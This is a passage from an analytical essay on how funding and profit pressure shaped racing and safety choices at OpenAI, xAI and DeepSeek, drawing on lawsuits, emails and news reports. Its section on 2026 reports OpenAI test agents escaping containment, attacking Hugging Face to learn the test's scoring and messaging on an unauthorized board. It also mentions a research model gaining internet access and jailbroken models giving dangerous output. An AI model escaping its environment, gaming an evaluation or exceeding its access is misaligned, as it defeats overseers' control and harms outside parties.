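| 2018 | 49.9 | 0 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 0 | 3.3 |

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to a January 2026 court ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). That included $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million in rent. When he suspended the quarterly payments in 2017, OpenAI had very little cash left. Altman later testified that it was "running the org on a shoestring" (*Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, The Verge). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised half of that.

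So OpenAI had no revenue pressure but plenty of money trouble, and a donor who could stop paying had a lot of power over it. But donations let it refuse some commercial conditions. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting its products. Musk wrote that the offer made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion clause.

Profitable companies had bid up researchers' pay, and OpenAI, though a charity, had to pay much of the going rate to hire the same people. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. In 2016 OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million, about a sixth of its spending that year.

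### What the founders wrote about Google

Most of the emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the ones released in court and the ones OpenAI published in its defense. Both sides picked messages that helped their case, and the emails don't include what the founders said on the phone. But the founders wrote them years before they had a product to defend.

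On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes this email under a heading that describes the founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. That reading seems generous, because Altman expressed a clear view in the email about who should develop AI first but wrote nothing about profit making it dangerous.

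Musk's messages were more anxious. On 19 February 2016 he asked his colleagues to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency" and to produce something significant within six to nine months. Three days later he wrote that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind", which was causing him "extreme mental stress". By 31 January 2018 he thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

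The fear behind this was that a rival could use AGI to take control. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared Musk's concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI had no customers, so nobody was worried about losing them to Google.

This correspondence comes about as close to showing racing in the strict sense as private messages can. The own-revenue version of the profit explanation can't account for it, and neither can the investor version, since donors could expect no financial return. The market-wide version could still be right, because Google's advertising profits paid for the lead that OpenAI wanted to close. But the founders said they wanted to close it because they distrusted Google and Hassabis, and they might have distrusted a rich government lab in much the same way.

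Personal gain still played some part. Altman's first email proposed "startup-like compensation" if the project worked, and early recruits were offered stock in companies backed by Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman then ran.

### The cost of compute and the 2017 talks

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk to explain why OpenAI needed far more machines. A large cluster used to help a lab run more experiments at once, an advantage modest enough that a university could compete with Google. New methods let a lab combine hundreds of chips to run a single experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

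A month later he listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI". First, it had to have the best AI results every year. Next, it had to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the machines and $5–6 million to run them for the next year. A charity raising $33 million a year could perhaps have afforded that. But Sutskever expected the hardware budget to grow exponentially every year, and he believed AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

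The idea of a for-profit came up within a day. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk sent them an article about Beijing's plans for AI and suggested that competition with China was another reason to change course. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

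The talks failed over who would be in charge. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI (2024) wrote in a December timeline of the dispute that he had registered a new company for this purpose on 15 September. Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the plan could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit. He later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018.

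The cost of compute was a real reason for the change, but the founders were also interested in money. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their September email that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Brockman wrote in his private notes that month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In May 2026 he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

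OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replied with longer extracts, in which Brockman and Sutskever ranked a well-funded nonprofit second among their options, behind a for-profit with suitable controls and ahead of quitting. Brockman also wrote in November 2017 that more dollars "right now" wouldn't make them move faster. The shortage he feared was still a year or more away, so the compute argument was a forecast, and it turned out to be a good one.

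The order of events matters more here than the mix of motives. The rivalry with Google existed in 2015, the demand for urgency came in early 2016, and the compute estimates and for-profit plan followed in June and July 2017. OpenAI seems to have decided to race and then changed its funding to pay for it. An analyst who looked only at events from 2019 onward would blame the new investors for urgency that began years before they arrived.

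Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tesla, warned Musk on 31 January 2018 that building a product would distract OpenAI from research and that investors might push it in the wrong directions.

### The charter and GPT-2

The same people who wanted to beat DeepMind also wrote one of the most cautious promises in the industry. OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter that if a safety-minded project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

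There is no obvious commercial reason for this promise, and it would be odd for a company with impatient shareholders to make it. But it was easy to make in 2018, when nobody was close to building AGI. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and it has never invoked the clause. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, on the grounds that working on policy and safety alone would not be enough. A lab that follows that principle has to keep up with the leaders until it stops competing with one of them.

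OpenAI showed other signs of care in this period. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety and that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". That same month Altman reported that safety staff had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling a digital currency, and OpenAI dropped the plan.

OpenAI acted on this caution with GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, to impersonate others and mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after watching for misuse and working with outside researchers.

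Many AI researchers were annoyed that OpenAI withheld the model. They argued that it was not dangerous enough to justify secrecy, that others could not check the results without it, and that talk of danger made for good publicity. Two graduates of Brown University trained a copy in August 2019 with about $50,000 worth of computing, which suggested that withholding the model delayed others by months at most. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

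The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself, but releasing it over nine months was a careful way to practice for stronger models. It also lost OpenAI goodwill among the researchers it wanted to hire. Withholding models also turned out to suit a business. In 2020 OpenAI kept the successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it, citing both safety and the need to pay for its research.

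### After the money changed

OpenAI announced its new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after GPT-2. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the total profit cap was more than $250 billion, and OpenAI had to reach it before the nonprofit received its share of the rest.

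Vinod Khosla, one of the first investors, put in $50 million through his firm. In an interview covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, he described his reasons as mainly geopolitical. He wanted another Western AI effort besides Google's, and did not want China to dominate. The investment looked so reckless that he sent his own backers an apology. It has since made a fortune, so his memory of his motives deserves some caution, but he was not demanding quick income from OpenAI.

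OpenAI said in a draft announcement that its daily work would stay the same and that it would focus on new technology, not commercial products. But soon afterward, in July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and received an exclusive license to commercialize one model for a year. Microsoft agreed to invest another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the new company.

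OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The *New York Times* reported a few months later that OpenAI's leaders had released it quickly, partly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Helen Toner, a member of the nonprofit's board, later said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. When the board dismissed Altman a year later, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The nonprofit's control was weakest when its decision threatened a lot of money, which fits well with the idea that pressure from investors drives the race.

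OpenAI's testing times match its funding dates less closely. GPT-4's six months of testing fell mostly in late 2022, when OpenAI had been selling access to models for two years and had to justify Microsoft's investment of billions of dollars. The reported drop in testing time did not come until o3, in early 2025. If the need for sales alone had shortened testing, the drop should have begun sooner. The arrival of strong rivals after ChatGPT fits the timing better, but ChatGPT also multiplied OpenAI's revenue and raised its investors' expectations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of competition from that of commercial pressure.

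The October 2025 restructuring came after that drop, so it can't have been the cause. The agreement with regulators left the nonprofit's board in charge, but ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* quotes a critic who asked whether OpenAI's nonprofit was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", and puts the nonprofit's stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion on paper.

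### The break-in and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's worst known safety failure happened in July 2026, nine months after the restructuring, when AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

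OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a product deadline is an unlikely cause. A charity with the same model could have made the same mistake, though it could hardly have afforded the model. The hurry to build stronger systems may have outpaced work on containment even with no launch date near.

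OpenAI then paused some of its training, which the own-revenue version would not lead us to expect. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold afterward. OpenAI also had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company then switched to running frontier training with no live internet connection.

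OpenAI had also cut off its own staff's access to a model earlier in the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model built for very long tasks had failed in ways that the usual pre-deployment tests did not catch.

These pauses had some commercial cost because they delayed models that OpenAI meant to sell. But they were short, and each followed a failure. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for caution, since another break-in would be very bad for a company that hopes to sell shares to the public.

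When OpenAI was a charity, it never announced a comparable pause, but its models then played video games and wrote short passages of text, and could not have hacked anyone. The 2026 record shows that a commercial lab will stop some work when the danger is obvious and recent. It is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if a risk were still hypothetical and a rival were close behind. OpenAI's charter promised that it would stand aside on its own in such a race, but in a 2026 policy statement it called instead for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

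### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, arguing that it had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. By the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, he had dropped 24 of his 26 claims. He wanted more than $130 billion for the nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict the same day. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped with any breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk vowed to appeal.

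The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. It is useful mainly for its documents, some of which come from people with no stake in Musk's side. In March 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, saw OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture and wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

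The case also shows that donors have little power over a charity once they have given. A law professor told Lichtenberg that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends its money can usually do nothing except stop giving, unless the charity lied to get the gift. OpenAI's donors freed it from the pressure to sell for a few years, but they had no reliable way to prevent that pressure from returning.

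### xAI

OpenAI dates the start of Musk's lab, xAI, to March 2023. That same month, Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He may have been sincere about both the letter and the lab, reasoning that if nobody would stop, he should take part. Altman had written roughly the same thing to him in 2015. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI was personal and went to court more than once. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets (*OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

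xAI was only partly an insulated lab. It released its chatbot, Grok, to paying subscribers of Musk's social network X in November 2023, so it had a product within eight months. But sales came nowhere near covering its costs. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month and expected about $500 million in revenue for the whole year. Musk's wealth and reputation filled the gap, and investors put in $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. The pressure grew in 2025, when xAI merged with X and borrowed $5 billion, because lenders want their interest on time. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, which gave it a parent with large revenues of its own, a little like DeepMind's position under Google.

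xAI moved very fast, building its first big data center in Memphis in 122 days. It powered the center with gas turbines, and environmental lawyers said many of them had no permits. Local officials replied that temporary turbines were exempt. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologized, but it launched Grok 4 a day after the episode without a safety report, and published one only in August. Around the start of 2026 users got Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children, and several governments opened investigations. xAI has also fought a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they train on. A district court refused to block the law, and the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision,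 according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

This is a bad record for a lab that could lose billions without closing, and it counts against the idea that labs cut corners mainly because they need sales. Some of it has little to do with money. Musk wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and he had to catch up after starting years late. The record is more consistent with the idea that labs cut corners because their investors want profit, since the people who funded xAI expected to get rich. The image scandal also had a commercial side, because Grok's tools drew people to X, and X first responded to complaints by limiting image generation in public replies to paying subscribers.

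## DeepSeek, paid for by a trading fund until 2026

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. Like Musk, he paid for an AI lab with a fortune he had made elsewhere, but he took no money from outside investors for three years. Few labs so close to the frontier have had so little reason to please investors. DeepSeek sold access to its models at low prices and let anyone download them for free, and it did not need the sales to pay its staff.

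If the need for revenue makes labs hasty and careless, DeepSeek should have been slow and careful. It was fairly unhurried with its main models. But it published little evidence of care, and its releases made several commercial rivals move faster.

### High-Flyer's money

The money came from High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Liang co-founded it in 2015. The firm that runs such a fund earns a yearly fee on clients' money and a share of their gains. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that the fund had reached 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, by 2021.

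High-Flyer began spending on AI long before ChatGPT. It built one supercomputer with 1,100 graphics processors for about 200 million yuan, then a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 1 billion yuan. In 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 to China, so DeepSeek started with a stock of chips that new competitors could not easily buy. Liang said in the interview that trading alone would have needed only a few of these chips. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

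He also said that High-Flyer had an adequate research budget and gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity, some of which it could redirect to DeepSeek. He had already talked to venture capital firms, but they were wary of funding research because they needed to sell their stakes one day and wanted products soon. DeepSeek was therefore independent partly because Liang had not found investors on his terms. This supports one step of the investor version of the profit explanation, since the investors he met would have pushed the lab towards sales.

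Accounts differ on whose money DeepSeek spent. The Information reported that it relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth, while *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) described High-Flyer as its owner. The difference matters little for how DeepSeek behaved, because Liang also controlled High-Flyer.

With this income, DeepSeek did not have to make money from AI, but its funding depended on the Chinese stock market. In early 2024, many Chinese quantitative funds lost heavily and regulators tightened the rules on their trading. Bloomberg reported that High-Flyer's funds gained about 57 percent on average in 2025. A few bad years in a row could have forced DeepSeek to look for customers or investors much sooner.

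### Liang's interviews of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Liang said that DeepSeek would do "research and exploration" and would not rush to build applications. When asked for a business reason, he said there probably wasn't one, because basic research pays back so little. He still expected to combine open publication with some commercial use, and he wanted even small developers to have cheap access to large models.

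DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sounded more confident in his second long interview, from July 2024, which is translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He had no short-term plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the American ban on advanced chips. He said his main goal was AGI and that other companies could build products on DeepSeek's models.

Liang gave practical reasons for releasing those models openly. He thought that keeping a method secret gave only a temporary lead, as OpenAI's rivals had shown by catching up, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that knew how to invent the next method. He also thought that the company lost nothing by publishing and that good researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French lab Mistral had both become more closed, Liang answered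 that DeepSeek would not.

ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, had often written to each other about the danger of Google winning. Liang did see a rivalry between countries. He said China could not remain a follower forever and should contribute to the technology instead of taking it from others.

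People tend to sound calmer in interviews than in private emails, so this contrast deserves some caution. But wounded national pride, which doesn't depend on sales, may be enough to make a lab want to reach the frontier.

### The price war

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, a model designed to need much less memory to run. DeepSeek charged about 1 yuan, or 14 US cents, per million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. According to the article ChinaTalk translated, this was about one-seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

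Zhipu, another Chinese start-up, cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance then priced its flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two models free within hours.

Liang said DeepSeek had set its price by working out its costs and adding a small margin, and he was very surprised when big companies with much higher costs matched it at a loss. He also said taking their users was not his main purpose. His account is plausible, because a company that wanted to capture the market would normally have advertised and built a popular app, and DeepSeek did neither at the time.

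This was spillover in reverse, because the lab without revenue pressure moved first and increased the pressure on everyone else. DeepSeek did not need to consider how its prices affected the industry's profits, but its rivals could not ignore those prices.

### How free of profit DeepSeek was

DeepSeek is an odd test of how a lab behaves without a profit motive, because a hedge fund manager runs it. It also had revenue from early on, as developers paid for its API, which let their own programs use its models. The 2024 article described the company as profitable, presumably on that service and before research costs.

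DeepSeek's profits could have been large. In early 2025 it published a calculation in which one day of use would bring in $562,027, against $87,072 in machine costs. DeepSeek called the revenue figure theoretical because it priced all use at the full rate for its R1 model, although much of that use was free or discounted. The cost figure left out research and training. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the theoretical revenue as what the API earned.

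According to a leaked record of a May 2026 meeting, Liang told investors that he set prices to recover the cost of new machines within ten months. That is a very good return, but he thought he could double the price and lose few customers. A firm trying to maximize its profit would have charged more. He also said that staff cheered in the company chat after DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been.

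But he also had no doubt that AGI would be worth an enormous amount. He compared current sales to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, and argued that leaving the sales to others made him more likely to reach AGI. Under the investor version of the profit explanation, Liang was an investor who expected a very large return and was happy to wait for it. Fan and Li put his wealth at $36 billion after the first outside investment, up from $16.7 billion.

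DeepSeek before 2026 is therefore a good test of the own-revenue version, because nothing forced it to sell products. It is a weaker test of the investor version because its owner stood to become very rich, although nobody else could tell him to hurry.

In January 2025 Bill Ackman, an American hedge fund manager, publicly wondered whether High-Flyer had bet that DeepSeek would make Nvidia's shares fall. He offered no evidence, and DeepSeek's R1 model had been public for a week before the shares fell.

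### Releases from V2 to V4.1

DeepSeek often released models soon after its rivals did, as the table shows. Ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known model trained to reason at length before replying, DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model.

| DeepSeek model | Release | A rival's release close to it |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 |
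| R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, announced 20 December 2024 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, the same day |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
| V4 | Late April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos preview, April 2026 |

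Release dates this close prove little about racing, because so many labs were releasing models that almost any date would fall near a rival's. DeepSeek was also copying an idea that OpenAI had shown to work, which usually takes less time than inventing one. Some of its release dates look like poor commercial choices, such as the day after Christmas for V3.

The wait for V4 is better evidence. DeepSeek released V3 less than eight months after V2 but took another 16 months to release V4, while its rivals kept releasing new flagships. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek wanted to release R2, the successor to R1, earlier than planned in May. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 several times but had not released a model called R2 by the time V4 came out. A company that needed to keep its new customers interested would have had a strong reason to call one of those updates R2.

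Restraint was probably not the main cause of the delay. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and had gone back to Nvidia's. In the leaked record Liang said that DeepSeek sized its models to fit the chips it had. He called V4 rough and said that one version every two or three months was a comfortable pace. V4.1 followed later in 2026.

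DeepSeek's working habits look relaxed. Liang told the investors that staff rarely worked overtime and that assigned tasks should fill no more than half their time. ChinaTalk concluded that he didn't sound like someone racing against time, but added that a lab that is behind has reason to hope the race will be long.

### Reactions to R1

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Investors feared that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed, so on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, a figure Linas recalled in a newsletter on the 2026 meeting.

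Altman called R1 impressive that evening and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence of racing, though it isn't clear which releases he meant. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but he had already promised it for around then.

Alibaba released a new model, Qwen2.5-Max, on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. Reuters took the unusual timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. OpenAI also became more open. Altman admitted that the company had been on the wrong side of history about releasing models openly, and in August 2025 it published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

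President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. China's leaders were more welcoming. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and another with President Xi Jinping in February.

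American labs also used DeepSeek in their policy arguments, though it sold almost nothing in America. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that R1 made limits on chip exports more important. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and argued in the same submission for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work.

DeepSeek did not need to be racing to speed up the market. Its rivals had revenue, share prices and customers to protect, so they reacted to its releases whatever its motives were. This fits the market-wide version of the profit explanation, even though DeepSeek was the lab least dependent on the market. Pride and fear of China also mattered, especially in Washington.

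### Safety tests

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its paper mentioned training to make the model harmless but contained no safety evaluation. A revised version, published in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, added one in its supplementary material. The evaluation covers public safety benchmarks, questions DeepSeek wrote itself, tests in many languages, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much higher when the model was combined with a system that checks conversations for dangerous content.

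People who run R1 on their own machines can leave that system out. DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give workable instructions for making explosives, and that further training could remove the model's protections. The company deserves some credit for disclosing these risks, though the warning would have been more useful before the release.

*Nature* reported that DeepSeek had added details about its training data and the model's safety in response to the journal's reviewers. DeepSeek had no large corporate customers demanding a safety report, but its researchers wanted a paper in a famous journal. The desire for scientific prestige can evidently replace some of the pressure to disclose that customers put on other labs, though it works more slowly.

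These tests mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how much it could help a capable attacker, which the safety frameworks of several American labs are meant to establish. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing a source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for severe risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek took more care than its public record shows, but outsiders can't judge how much more.

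Its technical reports are long and detailed, but those on V3 and V4 deal almost entirely with architecture, training and performance. Chinese law requires companies to test public chatbots for banned content, much of it political, so DeepSeek must do some testing that it doesn't describe. The Future of Life Institute has given DeepSeek poor grades on safety, and American government testers found its models much easier to misuse than American ones.

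DeepSeek's critics also accuse it of taking shortcuts. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on its models' output, against its terms of use. In the *Nature* material, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but said the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. ChinaTalk quotes Liang telling investors in 2026 that DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips", apparently meaning chips covered by American export rules. If he said it, DeepSeek was willing to get around a foreign legal restriction because of a shortage of chips rather than sales.

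The own-revenue version of the profit explanation fits DeepSeek poorly. In three years without revenue pressure, DeepSeek published a great deal of research but very little about dangers. Its models were usually some months behind the best American ones, which made limited testing less risky. But releasing the weights made mistakes permanent, so a careful lab in that position would have tested more before release.

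### The first outside money

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. According to a translated list of the main investments published by Sinocism (2026), Liang put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital put in 3 billion each, and a national fund for the AI industry put in 1 billion.

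Liang gave up very little control. A source cited in Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) said his large contribution would ensure he kept steering the company. The other investors joined through a partnership that Liang controls, so most of them have no vote. They also agreed not to sell for five years, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026).

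In April, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. Liang concluded that matching it would take far more data and compute than he could pay for alone, three people familiar with his thinking told The Information. DeepSeek turned to outside investors because of a rival's advance, rather than a shortage of cash for existing work. OpenAI's founders had turned to investors for much the same reason in 2017.

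Liang's explanation comes from the leaked record of the May meeting, which spread online in July. Fan and Li noted that Bloomberg had not verified the record, and DeepSeek did not respond to their questions. The record is probably genuine in substance, because TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the same priorities two months before the leak, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Liang was frustrated by the reports of his remarks.

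He said chips were the only real gap between China and the United States. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series processors, most of them delivered in the previous month or two. He believed that the largest American model used about 800 billion parameters at each step, while Chinese models used tens of billions. Training a model that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting research, and the whole 50 billion yuan would not cover it. He hoped to spend the money on chips within six months but doubted that he could find enough to buy.

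These figures complicate the Mythos story a little. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would not yet compete with the Americans at their scale and would first do better with smaller models. He said DeepSeek was one or two years behind and wanted to cut the gap to six months or even three. DeepSeek is trying to catch up, though less frantically than Musk.

He also wanted the round to help keep his staff. He called a stable team the company's only essential interest, and said the round had made people much less likely to leave because employees now held share options worth a lot of money. High-Flyer could pay salaries, but options are much more attractive once outside investors have put a price on the company. Rivals' pay seems to have put pressure on DeepSeek, as it did on OpenAI when it was a charity.

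Liang insisted that DeepSeek would keep putting AGI first, but acknowledged that it was a company and had to survive. He estimated that $1 billion a year from the API would cover all its costs, and said that DeepSeek might one day depend on business customers. If research stalled, selling access to existing models could support a listed company.

### The October round and the state

DeepSeek started a second funding round within weeks. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that its annualized revenue had reached at least $400 million by mid-July, and their sources said it was considering a listing in Shanghai in 2027. DeepSeek paused the round after the leak. ChinaTalk described Liang as furious and reported that he had also delayed the listing plans. A founder under pressure from his backers could hardly have treated new investors this way.

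The round resumed in the autumn. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relaying figures from The Information, reported that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors. The company had doubled its target partway through because Nvidia's chips kept getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two large state-backed financial firms, which each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The chipmakers SMIC and CXMT also invested. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites company registration records for many of the investors, so the evidence that they invested doesn't come only from anonymous sources.

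These investors may want different things. Private funds such as IDG Capital eventually have to return money to their own backers, and a listing would help them do that. A state telecoms company or a Chinese chipmaker may care more about DeepSeek running well on Chinese chips. Liang told investors in May that the government would not give the company any money, which is harder to believe after October. If DeepSeek speeds up from now on, analysts will have to separate the influence of profit from that of the Chinese state.

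Even with both rounds, DeepSeek has much less money than its American rivals. Semafor reported in June that Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion and OpenAI $122 billion. It also cited an analyst who saw little reason for DeepSeek to match their budgets while it couldn't buy the same hardware.

### Changes since June 2026

DeepSeek's change in ownership and some of its spending are visible. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) listed model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment as the purposes of the October funding, and cited reports that DeepSeek was building a large data center in Inner Mongolia. Revenue has also grown, but the sales behind the July figure came mostly from work done before any outsider invested.

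The investors' effect on DeepSeek's pace is still unclear. Outsiders can count releases, but there have been few since June, and DeepSeek would have released updates to V4 under any owner. With more chips, it will probably release bigger models more often. That alone would not show that investors had pressed for them, because Liang wanted more chips before he had investors.

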